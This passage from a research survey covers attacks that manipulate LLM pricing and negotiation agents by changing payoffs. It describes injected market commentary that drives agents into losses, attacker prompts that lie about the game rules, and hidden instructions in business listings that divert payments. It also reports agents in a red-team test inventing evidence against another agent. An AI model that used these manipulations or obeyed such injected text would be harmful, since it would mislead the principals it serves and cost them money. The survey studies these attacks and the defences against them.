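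A change of setting can have a similar effect. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares prompts that present a game as business with prompts that present it as sharing between friends. Across three models and four games, the friendly version raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points with the payoffs unchanged. This estimate was recalculated from published rates, not measured in a new experiment, and was deliberately lowered to be conservative.

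Instructions about character are no more dependable. In Han, Huynh and colleagues' experiment, Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative, at every scale. All five models did so at the two smallest scales. Han, Huynh and colleagues could not establish why. A seller that tells its agent to maximise profit therefore cannot assume that the agent will become more sensitive to payoffs.

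Zhu (2025), in *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, suggests a way to include this in the theory. In Zhu's model, the players choose prompts instead of actions, and the language model turns each prompt into a probability for each action. An equilibrium is a pair of prompts that neither player would want to change alone. Some strategies may not correspond to any available prompt, so behaviour can differ from the Nash equilibrium of the payoff table. An attacker would have to predict how the sellers will rewrite their prompts after the payoffs change, and how the language model will respond to the new prompts. No experiment has tested Zhu's model so far.

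### How large a margin an attack needs

For agents that choose the better action only with some probability, the supplier has to pay for reliability. A common description of such agents is the logit rule. If the target action is better than the only alternative by a margin ι, the agent chooses it with probability

*p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λι)),*

where λ measures how sensitive the agent is to payoffs. At a margin of zero the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches a rational player. Solving for the margin gives

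*ι = ln(p / (1 − p)) / λ.*

Ferraz and colleagues estimated λ from their models' choices. It was about 2 per point on the scale from 1 to 4 for the three models that answered immediately. Suppose the two sellers' agents have the same sensitivity per unit of profit and choose independently. Making High dominant for both by a margin of ι costs 8 + 4ι, as calculated in the section on pure strategies.

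| Margin | Each seller prices High | Both price High | One-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 25.5% | 8.04 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 53% | 10 |
| 1 | 88% | 78% | 12 |
| 2 | 98% | 96% | 16 |
| 2.3 | 99% | 98% | 17.2 |

With a margin of 0.01, which is enough for rational players, the supplier spends 8.04 and gets the target profile about a quarter of the time. The payment still has some effect, because in the original game Low is better by 2 and each seller would price High only 1.8% of the time. But getting 99% compliance from each seller costs more than twice the 8.04. The cost is higher still when sellers have more actions. If each seller had ten prices to choose from and all nine alternatives were worse by the same margin, 99% compliance would require a margin of about 3.4.

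The cheaper table, which cost 6.03 and only makes High-High the unique equilibrium, does far worse. It relied on Seller 1 predicting that Seller 2 would price High, but the estimates of λ assume that each agent treats its opponent as equally likely to price High or Low. Under that assumption, Seller 1 would expect 3.5 from High and about 4.5 from Low, and would choose High only 12% of the time. Seller 2 would choose High 50.5% of the time, so the sellers would reach the equilibrium in about 6% of rounds. McMahan and colleagues' advice to set the margin above the players' tolerance for small losses would not fix this unless the supplier also made High better than Low against an opponent equally likely to choose either.

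These figures are only a rough guide to the size of the problem. In Ferraz and colleagues' games, the average advantage of one action over the other was always 0, 1 or 2 points, so nobody has measured how these models respond to an advantage of 0.01. Sensitivity may also depend on the range of the payoffs rather than their absolute size. The sellers' profits run from 1 to 8, a range of 7 instead of 3. If λ shrinks in proportion, to about 0.86, the margin for 99% compliance rises to about 5.4 and the cost to more than 29.

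The supplier also cannot count on larger stakes to make agents more rational. In the ten-round dilemma, multiplying the penalties by 1,000 made defection better by at least 2,000 in any single round. A logit player with a fixed λ would then almost never cooperate, yet Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated at least 68% of the time at every scale. This may be partly because players in a repeated game can hope for cooperation in return.

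An agent that complies 88% of the time on average may not be choosing at random. Ferraz and colleagues had their models give the single most likely answer, so the variation they measured is between games and formats. Foster likewise found that Gemma 4, playing as Row, chose Top in all 40 replies to 65 of 72 prompt versions with uneven prizes. A supplier facing one seller with one fixed prompt might therefore find that the seller always complies or never does, and if it never does, waiting for more rounds would not help.

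### Changing prices without changing payoffs

If presentation can outweigh payoffs, an attacker might change the presentation instead of the payoffs. Lee and Park (2026) tested this in *Market Signal Injection*, using simulated markets where language models set prices. In their attack, one firm alters the market information that reaches a rival's pricing agent. The firm cannot change the rival's instructions or model, and it gives the agent no orders. It might gain this access through an intermediary that formats price data or supplies commentary, although Lee and Park do not claim that anyone has done so in a real market.

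The attack has three forms. Formatting changes how competitors' prices appear, for example "147 cents" instead of "1.47". Reordering lists the firms in a different order. Commentary adds a sentence such as "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand." Some formatting variants also round prices or reveal extra digits, so they change some of the information as well as its presentation.

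Each market had two or three identical firms with a cost of $1 per unit, and ran for 300 rounds. The agents knew the demand formula, saw the last five rounds, and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. With two firms, the equilibrium price is about $1.47 and the price that maximises joint profit is about $1.92. Lee and Park measured the firms' average profit in the last 50 rounds on an index where 0 is the equilibrium profit and 1 is the highest joint profit. An index value of about −1.95 means zero profit, and lower values mean the firms sell at a loss.

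The table shows the effect of the sentence about stagnating conditions in markets with two firms. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Model | Index without the sentence | Index with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.75 | −2.47 | −0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.53 | −1.92 | −1.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −1.45 | −1.90 | −0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −1.60 | −1.94 | −0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.19 | −3.95 | −2.76 |
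| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | −1.83 | −1.88 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.08 | −3.78 | −2.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.15 | −3.84 | −3.69 |
| Gemma-2-27B | −1.85 | −1.89 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | −1.95 | −2.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 | −2.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 | −1.13 |

The sentence wiped out almost all of GPT-4o's profit and turned Gemma-2-9B's profit of about 21 cents per potential customer into a loss of about 22 cents. Larger models were not consistently safer. Profits barely changed for Gemma-2-27B and Qwen2.5-72B, but both were earning close to nothing before the attack, so their results are weak evidence of how they would behave in a profitable market. None of the twelve models is current, so the size of the effect on today's pricing agents is unknown.

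Formatting and reordering had smaller and less predictable effects, and some raised profits. Averaged over all seven formatting variants, the index for Llama-3.1-8B rose by 1.28. That increase would interest a supplier that wants high prices, but it may not be stable. Without any attack, the same model's index was −1.19 in this set of runs and 0.79 in a separate set, a difference larger than the formatting effect. The stagnation sentence did damage in both sets.

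The attack also spread to firms whose information Lee and Park had not altered. In two-firm markets, when they attacked one firm with the stagnation sentence or one about aggressive competitors, the other firm's price moved 83% to 99% as much as the target's. In three-firm markets, the range was 65% to 99%. Some response is rational, because a firm usually does best to cut its price when a rival does. But by Lee and Park's formulas, a profit-maximising firm near the two-firm equilibrium would match only about 42% of a small cut. The agents seem to have copied each other's price cuts instead of calculating their best replies.

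This makes the attack a poor way for a firm to make money, at least in the short run, because the attacker's own price and profit fall along with the target's. A large buyer would have a clearer motive, since customers gain from the lower prices, and so would a rival that can survive losses for longer than the target.

Lee and Park used two controls to check that the sentence's content caused the effect. In the first, they inserted neutral sentences in the same place, such as one saying that firms in the market set prices over several rounds. None of the nine combinations of model and neutral sentence produced a statistically significant change. Pooled together, however, the neutral sentences lowered the index for Llama-3.1-8B by 0.74, so extra text alone can lower the index. The stagnation sentence lowered it by a further 3.14 for that model, 1.12 for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.31 for Gemma-2-9B.

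The other control replaced the language models with a program that calculates each firm's best price from the demand formula. It settled at the equilibrium, with an index of 0, regardless of the commentary, which it does not read. This result confirms that the agents had all the numbers they needed to price well, but it does not show that ignoring the commentary is always right. A remark about demand is redundant when the agent knows the demand formula, but a remark that competitors are slashing prices could help it predict what they will do next.

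By the measures in the earlier sections, this attack's one-time and running costs are both zero, because no payoff changes. However, the attacker can no longer choose a target and prove that the players will adopt it. A sentence about stabilising conditions and steady demand lowered GPT-4o-mini's index from 0.59 to −1.89, hardly affected Claude Haiku 4.5, and raised the index for Qwen2.5-7B by 0.97 in the control runs. An attacker would have to test each sentence on the model it wanted to influence, and test again whenever the seller changed models.

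## Agents from different vendors in one market

Most experiments in the previous section paired a model with copies of itself. In a real market, the two sellers might buy their pricing agents from different companies that did not design them to work together. Economists and lawyers would call each seller a principal and its software an agent, which acts for the principal in dealings with parties whose interests differ. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which tests how well AI agents bargain for their users, uses these terms.

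Agents from different vendors fit the model of independent players fairly well. Each serves its own seller, and neither can give the other orders. A company that ran both agents could get high prices by rewriting their instructions, without changing payoffs. When separate companies run them, changing their incentives may be the only way to influence both. Third parties often set those incentives. For example, a marketplace charges fees and ranks offers, a supplier grants rebates, and a regulator imposes penalties.

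The fit is weaker if both sellers use the same vendor. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) treats the language models that guide many users, rather than the users themselves, as the players. A single model that set both prices to maximise the sellers' combined profit would choose High-High, for a total of 12 instead of 6, without any payment from the supplier. However, the paper also gives conditions under which a one-shot game between such models has exactly the same equilibrium outcomes as the original game.

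Agents from different vendors may not be equally sensitive to payoffs, which also makes the attack harder. Under the logit rule, an agent with a sensitivity of 2 per unit of profit needed a margin of 2.3 to comply 99% of the time. If the other seller's agent had a sensitivity of only 0.5, it would need a margin of about 9.2. A supplier that knew which agent was which could make High dominant for both at a one-time cost of about 31, but one that did not know would have to give both the larger margin, at a cost of about 45. Anything less than dominance would be risky, because one vendor's agent would then have to predict what another vendor's agent will do.

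### Who could change the payoffs

A marketplace operator has the widest reach. It can raise or lower a seller's payoff through commissions, rankings and penalties, and it sees much of what the agents do. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue that platforms should use such powers for the common good, for example by adjusting what they charge for each software request, but they have not tested this proposal. The most doubtful assumption here is that the players respond rationally. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies a platform that uses reputation penalties to keep language-model sellers honest. The platform sees only noisy and biased complaints, and a penalty designed for a perfectly rational seller may not change the behavior of one that reacts to the wording of its prompt. A platform can also revise its fees at any time, so the agents have less reason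 to treat the new payoffs as fixed.

A supplier controls only its own terms of sale, so it can raise a seller's profit with a rebate but lower it only by charging more. The supplier also has to know the original payoffs, which depend partly on the agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, found that differences between providers can matter as much as differences in capability among one provider's models. It also notes that some of its results apply only to the model versions tested. A rebate that is large enough this month could therefore be too small after a vendor updates its model. The idea that a supplier could steer language-model agents with rebates is an inference from the theory and from the experiments on how models respond to payoffs.

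A rival can change the other players' payoffs by what it does in the market, although as a player it cannot simply fix the rules in advance. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses this effect as a possible remedy for high prices, adding a third firm that sets random prices around the two-firm equilibrium of about $1.47. The third firm takes some of the demand, which changes how much the two agents sell at any given price, while their instructions stay the same. Another version instead adds a warning that a regulator may impose penalties, which changes the expected payoffs only if the agents believe it. A rival could also leave the payoffs alone and alter the market commentary that an agent reads, as in Lee and Park's attack.

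An intruder can raise or lower any figure it can reach, and doesn't have to pay for rebates. But the theory usually assumes that all players see the same altered payoff table. Two sellers with different vendors probably keep separate records, so an intruder who breaks into one system changes only one player's view of the game. Yao and colleagues showed that falsifying a single firm's observed profits can move the equilibrium, but their firms used known learning algorithms instead of language models. An intruder could reach both sellers at once through a shared source of information, such as a platform's reputation scores.

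### The order in which offers arrive

A platform can also influence the sellers through the agents that buy from them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by language-model agents. The customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid. A purchase had value only if it included everything the customer had asked for.

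The customers' agents accepted the first proposal to arrive 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The order of the search results had much less effect on the stronger models, but Qwen3-4B chose the last of three identical businesses 57% of the time in one market and 67% in the other.

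Longer lists of search results made the purchases worse. In the large restaurant market, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced the customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Vendors have since replaced these models, so the effect sizes may be out of date.

A platform that decides which offer to deliver first could use this preference to change the sellers' payoffs. Suppose a customer's agent accepts the first of two offers nine times in ten and the second otherwise, whatever the prices. A sale earns the seller 10 at the High price and 6 at the Low price. If both sellers charge the same, the platform picks the order at random. If they don't, it follows a rule:

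| Rule and seller's own price | Other seller prices High | Other seller prices Low |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper offer first: High | 5 | 1 |
| Cheaper offer first: Low | 5.4 | 3 |
| Dearer offer first: High | 5 | 9 |
| Dearer offer first: Low | 0.6 | 3 |

Low is dominant under the first rule, which puts the sellers in a prisoner's dilemma, and High is dominant under the second. The switch has a one-time cost of 25.6. Once both sellers price High, the order is random, so there is no running cost and someone watching the market would see nothing unusual.

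This scheme is hypothetical, and it works only if agents prefer the first offer even when the second is cheaper. Bansal and colleagues expect they would, and warn that businesses may gain more from responding faster than from improving what they sell.

### Choosing which vendor's agent to use

Each seller has to choose an agent before any agent sets a price, and the best choice may depend on what the other seller chooses. Madmon and Tennenholtz call this the agent design game. Each action is an agent, meaning a particular model with its prompt and tools. Each payoff is what the seller expects to earn when the chosen agents interact, minus the cost of the seller's agent. This is a normal-form game, so the methods for changing payoffs apply to it too.

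In one example, two players negotiate a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and Player 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 1: Expensive | Player 1: Cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2: Expensive | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Player 2: Cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Player 2: Expensive with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
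| Player 2: Cheap with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

At the only equilibrium, both players use cheap models, Player 2 uses the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. Both would be better off with expensive models and no tool, but Player 1 could then gain 0.93 by deviating, and Player 2 could gain 0.81. By the price formula for promises, keeping them at that profile would cost 1.74 per negotiation, about five times the 0.34 it would add to their combined payoff.

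Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that the platform could ban the tool. Both players would then use cheap models without it, and their combined payoff would rise from 7.80 to 8.47. A fee of 0.06 for using the tool would have the same effect. Player 2 would earn 3.84 with the tool and 3.85 without it, so Player 2 would not use it and the platform would never collect the fee. This fee works only if Player 2 predicts that Player 1 will choose the cheap model. A fee above 0.23 would make going without the tool dominant for Player 2.

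With either fee, Player 1 gains 0.72 and Player 2 loses 0.05. Whoever sets the price of models and tools can therefore favour one side with a very small change. Vendors can do this, although these studies contain no evidence that any has. Madmon and Tennenholtz point out that open-source and decentralised systems often have no central authority that could impose such charges.

Other researchers have begun to fill in the payoffs of this game. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) defines a similar game that includes the cost of running each model, and *CoopEval* (2026) gives payoff tables for pairs of models in games that test cooperation. Anthropic's *Project Deal* provides some evidence from trade in real goods. Its agents negotiated over people's belongings and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In a parallel experiment, people represented by Claude Opus 4.5 got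 better results than those represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This shows that the choice of agent affects payoffs, but it does not compare vendors, because both models come from Anthropic.

### Releasing a model that nobody uses

A player may be able to profit by making a new model available, even if nobody uses it. In *The Poisoned Apple Effect*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) study two players, Alice and Bob, who each choose a language model to act for them. Before they choose, a regulator sets the rules of the market, such as whether the agents may exchange free text and how much they know about each other. The regulator predicts which models the players will choose under each set of rules, and picks the set that makes the outcome as fair or as efficient as possible.

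The payoffs come from a public data set of 80,100 simulated games, in which 13 models from six vendors made about 587,000 decisions. The games are of three types. In bargaining, the players divide a sum that loses value with delay. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller try to agree on a price. In persuasion, a seller who knows the quality of a product tries to convince a buyer to purchase it. The regulator can choose from 8 sets of rules in bargaining and persuasion and 12 in negotiation.

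Shapira and colleagues computed the equilibria for all 8,178 possible sets of two or more models. They then compared each set with the same set plus one new model, which gave 53,079 comparisons for each family of games and each regulatory aim. They call a release a "poisoned apple" if the regulator changes the rules, one player gains while the other loses, and neither player uses the new model.

The main example is a bargaining game with a regulator that wants fairness, measured as 1 − 4(p − 0.5)², where p is Alice's share, so an equal split scores 1. At first the players can choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B or Llama 3.3 70B. Alice then releases Gemini 1.5 Pro, which becomes available to both players.

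| | Alice's model | Bob's model | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| After it, under the old rules | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
| After it, under the new rules | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

Under the old rules, neither player knows how much the other loses from delay. If the regulator kept these rules, Alice would switch to the new model and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules under which both players know this, which raises fairness to 0.990. Alice ends up with 0.52 and Bob with 0.46, and neither uses Gemini 1.5 Pro.

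Alice's release works by making the regulator's original rules a worse choice. Nobody uses the released model in the final equilibrium, and removing an unused strategy cannot upset an equilibrium, so the final pair of models was already an equilibrium under the new rules before the release. The regulator had not chosen those rules because the old ones gave a fairer result.

Unlike the attacks described so far, Alice's move adds strategies to the game, as a new row and column in the payoff table, and leaves the existing payoffs unchanged. Those payoffs change only when the regulator responds by replacing one table with another.

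In this example, the regulator could restore the original game by banning Gemini 1.5 Pro. But when Shapira and colleagues let the regulator ban one model, poisoned apples became more common. In the three families of games, the rate rose from 25.0% to 40.6%, from 12.8% to 23.3% and from 18.3% to 35.7%. A regulator with a single ban may already be using it on another model before the release, and would have to lift that ban to exclude the new one. The regulator also has many more combinations of rules and bans, so its best choice after a release can be very different from its best choice before. If the regulator can ban many models, it can exclude the new one along with the others, and the rate falls again.

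All of this evidence is simulated, and Shapira and colleagues describe the data as payoff estimates for hypothetical games, not measurements of deployed markets. The models are old. The data set averages only about 17 games per pair of models under each set of rules, so chance may account for some of the small payoff differences that decide which models the players choose. The regulator in the study predicts the equilibrium and changes the rules without delay or expense, which real regulators can rarely do.

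### Opponents that lie about the payoffs

An opponent that cannot change an agent's payoffs may still be able to mislead the agent about them. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Profit is the Red Team* with an attacker that learned from its profits. A search program wrote several versions of the attacker's prompt, kept the most profitable, varied them and tried again, without a list of known attacks. The researchers call the method profit-driven red teaming, after the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

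The four games were dividing a sum, a sealed-bid auction, a sale, and the joint funding of a project. In the first, the players divide 100 and each has a cost of 30, so an agreement leaves a combined surplus of 40. A player who refuses gets 0. The table gives averages over 20 games.

| Target model | Attacker's surplus before the search | Attacker's surplus after it | Target's surplus after it | Target's surplus with protective rules |
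|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

Before the search, the attacker got about half of the surplus. After it, every target lost money on average, although it could have avoided the loss by refusing. GPT-OSS-120B accepted an average of 5 out of 100. For GPT-5.2, the attacker's and target's surpluses add up to 26 instead of 40, which is consistent with GPT-5.2 reaching agreement in 13 of the 20 games, losing about 20 each time, and refusing in the other seven.

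Many of the attacker's messages made false claims about the rules. In one, it said that a player's surplus was the total minus that player's share, so an offer of 25 was really worth 75. In an auction for an item worth 30 to each bidder, it said that the system would count any bid above 3 as 0. A target that believes such a claim is in effect playing a game with different payoffs, in which the bad choice looks best. The attacker is misrepresenting the target's payoffs, unlike the water company in *Inception*, which lied only about its own.

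To protect the targets, Wang and colleagues had each model study its worst games and write a short list of rules, then added the list to that model's prompt. All six models then made a profit against the same attacker. In preliminary tests against attackers that had searched again, most of the protected agents still did well, but a minority needed further rounds of attack and repair.

Losses are much rarer when nobody has tuned the lies to the target. Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, generated about 30,000 bargaining strategies from 2,500 Wikipedia articles. Some were absurd, such as a buyer's claim that a mathematical limit in its payment software stopped it from paying more. The researchers counted how often the seller's agent sold coffee beans for less than the $4 each was worth to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 0.2% of interactions, GPT-5.1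 in 0.5% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. In 1,000 games without these strategies, the GPT agents never made a loss-making deal.

Bansal and colleagues also found large differences between models when businesses put fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, hidden instructions often diverted all payments to the dishonest business.

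Agents can give away most of the value even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. In *SocialReasoning-Bench*, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each acted as a buyer against Gemini 3 Flash as the seller. They closed nearly every deal, but at prices that left almost all of the surplus to the seller. Telling them to bargain hard for the user helped only a little. Gemini did badly as a buyer even against itself, so the advantage the seller gets from making the first offer may matter more than the choice of vendor. These results make the effect of a payoff change harder to predict, because an agent that accepts poor deals may not pursue the extra profit that the change offers its principal.

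### Attacks on agents in use

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes the closest thing to a payoff attack on running agents. The test took place on an internal Microsoft platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had been active for weeks. They posted in forums, sent money, traded goods and voted on each other's contributions. Agents with low reputation scores lost access to some tools, so votes could affect an agent's earnings.

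The testers got one agent to post a false warning about another and prompted a few more to back the warning. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence. One agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. An attacker who could direct votes this way could, in principle, punish any behaviour it wanted to discourage. But the testers were trying to damage one agent's reputation, not to install an equilibrium, and all the agents used OpenAI models.

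Huang, Payne and colleagues also recount a case from outside the laboratory, which *The Wall Street Journal* reported. Journalists persuaded an AI agent running a vending machine to give away snacks and accept deals at a loss, partly by showing it fake documents. They deceived the agent about its situation without changing its payoffs.

None of these studies documents an attack in which someone changed the payoffs of deployed agents from different vendors. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a payoff change can look like an ordinary discount, fee or ranking rule.

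## Detecting and resisting payoff changes

A defender can learn more from the size of a payoff change than from its appearance. If every player would lose by deviating from an equilibrium, it remains an equilibrium under small enough payoff changes, so a defender only has to catch changes large enough to eliminate that loss for some player.

### How much change an equilibrium can absorb

Suppose that no entry in the payoff table changes by more than d. A player who considers deviating compares the payoff of the equilibrium action with that of an alternative. At worst, the first falls by d and the second rises by d, which narrows the gap by 2d. A strict equilibrium in which every deviation loses a player at least m therefore remains an equilibrium whenever d is below m/2. Under the same condition, a dominant action that beats every alternative by at least m remains dominant.

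In the two-seller game, Low beats High by 2 in all four comparisons. If every payoff moves by less than 1, Low is still dominant for both sellers and Low-Low remains the only equilibrium. Just above 1, the supplier can reverse all four comparisons at once. Here it raises every payoff for High by 1.01 and lowers every payoff for Low by the same amount:

| | Seller 2: High | Seller 2: Low |
|---|---|---|
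| Seller 1: High | 7.01, 7.01 | 2.01, 6.99 |
| Seller 1: Low | 6.99, 2.01 | 1.99, 1.99 |

High is now dominant by 0.02, so the supplier has installed High-High.

A successful attack is also limited in how badly it can mislead a single player. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove that any equilibrium of the altered game is a 2d-approximate equilibrium of the original, meaning that no player could gain more than 2d by deviating alone. No deviation brings a gain in the altered game, and returning to the original payoffs raises the payoff from deviating by at most d and lowers the payoff from the equilibrium strategy by at most d. The bound also holds for mixed strategies, because an expected payoff is an average of entries and changes by no more than the largest change in any entry. At High-High in the table above, d is 1.01,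 and a seller could gain 2 by undercutting at the original payoffs, just inside the limit of 2.02.

Players can lose much more than 2d together. Suppose an attacker falsifies two of one hunter's payoffs in the stag hunt. It lowers the payoff for catching a stag together from 4 to 2.99, and raises from 2 to 3.01 the payoff for chasing a hare while the other hunter waits for the stag. Chasing hares is now dominant for this hunter, so the other chases hares too. Each really gets 1 instead of 4, although neither could do better by deviating alone. But in a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy from the altered table secures at least v − 2d, where v is the original value.

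The m/2 limit gives less protection to agents that choose the better action only with some probability. If the supplier moves every payoff by 0.9, Low is still dominant, but only by 0.2. Under the logit rule with a sensitivity of 2, each seller's chance of pricing High then rises from 1.8% to about 40%. Checking payoffs also misses attacks made through market commentary, like the one by Lee and Park.

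### What a monitor should measure

The limit of 1 applies to the largest change to any single payoff. The one-time cost adds up all the changes, and it gives a different picture of the same attacks:

| Supplier's aim | Largest single change must exceed | Total change must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Low-Low from being an equilibrium | 1 | 2 |
| Make High-High a strict equilibrium | 1 | 4 |
| Make High-High the only equilibrium | 1 | 6 |
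| Make High dominant for both sellers | 1 | 8 |

The smallest total change that makes High-High the only equilibrium is 6.03. The supplier could change three payoffs by 2.01 each, or split each change between the two payoffs being compared and change six payoffs by 1.005 each. An alarm triggered by any single change above 1.5 would detect the first version but not the second. An alarm triggered by a total change above 5 would detect both, but the supplier could still make High-High a strict equilibrium alongside Low-Low with a total change of 4.02, which is below that threshold. A defender who knows only that "changes are below 5" therefore needs to find out whether the limit applies to each payoff's change or to the sum of the changes.

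Limiting the total change in payoffs to less than m protects a strict equilibrium, because no comparison can move by more than the total. In a large table, such a limit produces false alarms. If each seller had ten prices, there would be 200 payoffs, and rounding each by 0.01 could add up to 2 without moving any comparison by more than 0.02. Monitoring actual payments is even less effective, because a supplier pays nothing if it alters only the payoffs for outcomes the sellers never reach.

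Neither measure works when players choose from a continuous range. In *Robust equilibria in continuous games*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) point out that an arbitrarily small payoff change can stop any equilibrium in such a game from being one. For example, if the two firms whose market price is 12 minus their total output can each produce at most 3, then in equilibrium each produces 3 and earns 18. A firm that cut its output by 0.01 would lose only about 0.03, so an attacker could make the cut worthwhile by adding 0.04 to the firm's profit at that output alone.

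Lotidis and colleagues therefore measure changes to the slope of the payoffs. Each firm's profit rises by 3 per unit of output as output approaches the limit, so producing 3 remains its best choice among nearby outputs as long as the attacker changes the slope by less than 3. The equilibria that survive every small change of this kind lie at extreme points of the players' sets of options, where each player's payoff falls at a nonzero rate as that player moves away. Lotidis and colleagues also prove that a broad family of learning algorithms, including multiplicative weights, converges to these equilibria with high probability even when the feedback is noisy.

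### Comparing stated payoffs with results

An agent that keeps its own copy of the rules can reject some false claims immediately. The targets in Wang and colleagues' bargaining game had a cost of 30, so subtracting it from an offer of 25 would have shown a loss of 5, not the surplus of 75 that the attacker claimed.

When the payoffs are uncertain, the agent needs data. Suppose that single results vary over a range of width c and that the agent has N independent results for every combination of actions. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all K averages are within

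*c √(ln(2K/δ) / 2N)*

of the true payoffs. If the sellers' results vary over a range of 10, then 1,154 results for each of the four price combinations put all eight averages within 0.5 of the truth with 95% probability. A stated payoff within 0.5 of its average is then less than 1 from the truth, too close to upset Low-Low. With ten prices per seller, the same accuracy takes about 1,800 results for each of 100 combinations, or 180,000 rounds. An algorithm in the same paper saves data by no longer sampling combinations once the results so far have ruled them out as equilibria.

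The sellers will not get these results from ordinary play, because both price Low in the original game and have no experience of High. Testing High 1,154 times against a Low price would cost a seller about 2,300 in profit, whether or not anyone was attacking.

The smallest change that achieves the supplier's goal leaves the payoffs at High-High at 6, so after the attack, complying sellers always receive what the table lists. A seller has to undercut to find out whether the listed payoff for undercutting is false. If it is, the seller earns 8 instead of 6. If the supplier has imposed a real penalty, the seller receives the payoff in the new table, and the mismatch with older records shows only that the game has changed.

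A defender who starts from the stated equilibrium has far fewer payoffs to check. In a zero-sum game with 100 actions per player, a strict equilibrium depends only on the 199 entries in its row and column. If those are genuine, the equilibrium is genuine and unique, whatever an attacker has done to the other 9,801. In a general-sum game, the corresponding check confirms that the profile was already an equilibrium, but not that it was the only one. For example, a hunter who verified both-hare would not learn that the attacker had removed both-stag as an equilibrium.

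Without such a starting point, a small change can be very hard to find. Milionis and Pires (2026), in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, study how bidders can test whether an auction rewards honest bidding when they can submit bids but cannot see how the auction works. If a share ε of the auction's responses would have to change for it to reward honest bidding, about n/ε trials are enough to detect this with n bidders, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 20 bidders and ε at 1%, that is on the order of 2,000 trials. But finding a single violation can take on the order of 2ⁿ trials, or about a million for 20 bidders.

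Attackers can also make a payoff table look normal by using only permitted values, as Wu and Han and colleagues note, but this requires larger changes. Making Rock-Rock the equilibrium using only wins, draws and losses means reversing two results, which changes each affected entry by 2 and is obvious to anyone who knows the rules. Players who must rely on noisy results instead need about a quarter as much data to detect a change twice as large.

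An attacker who targets a mixed equilibrium avoids a different clue, the pure equilibrium that Wu and colleagues expect to make players suspicious. A defender who searches only for suspiciously simple solutions would therefore miss the attack, but could detect it by comparing individual payoffs with past results. The m/2 limit doesn't apply because a mixed equilibrium has a margin of zero, but the defender can still use the 2d bound.

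A narrow margin is a better warning sign for pure targets, because the cheapest attacks leave the target only slightly better than the alternatives. Sellers who know stated payoffs may be wrong by up to 0.25 could refuse to rely on any equilibrium with a margin of 0.5 or less. The supplier would then need a margin above 0.5 in each of the three comparisons it reverses, which would raise its cost from just over 6 to more than 7.5. The rule would also make the sellers reject some genuine equilibria.

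### Signatures and commitments

A digital signature can protect a payoff table on its way from the issuer to the players. If the supplier signed its rebate schedule, each seller could check that nobody had altered it. Sellers with different vendors could also compare short codes computed from their copies. The codes would differ if an intruder had changed only one copy.

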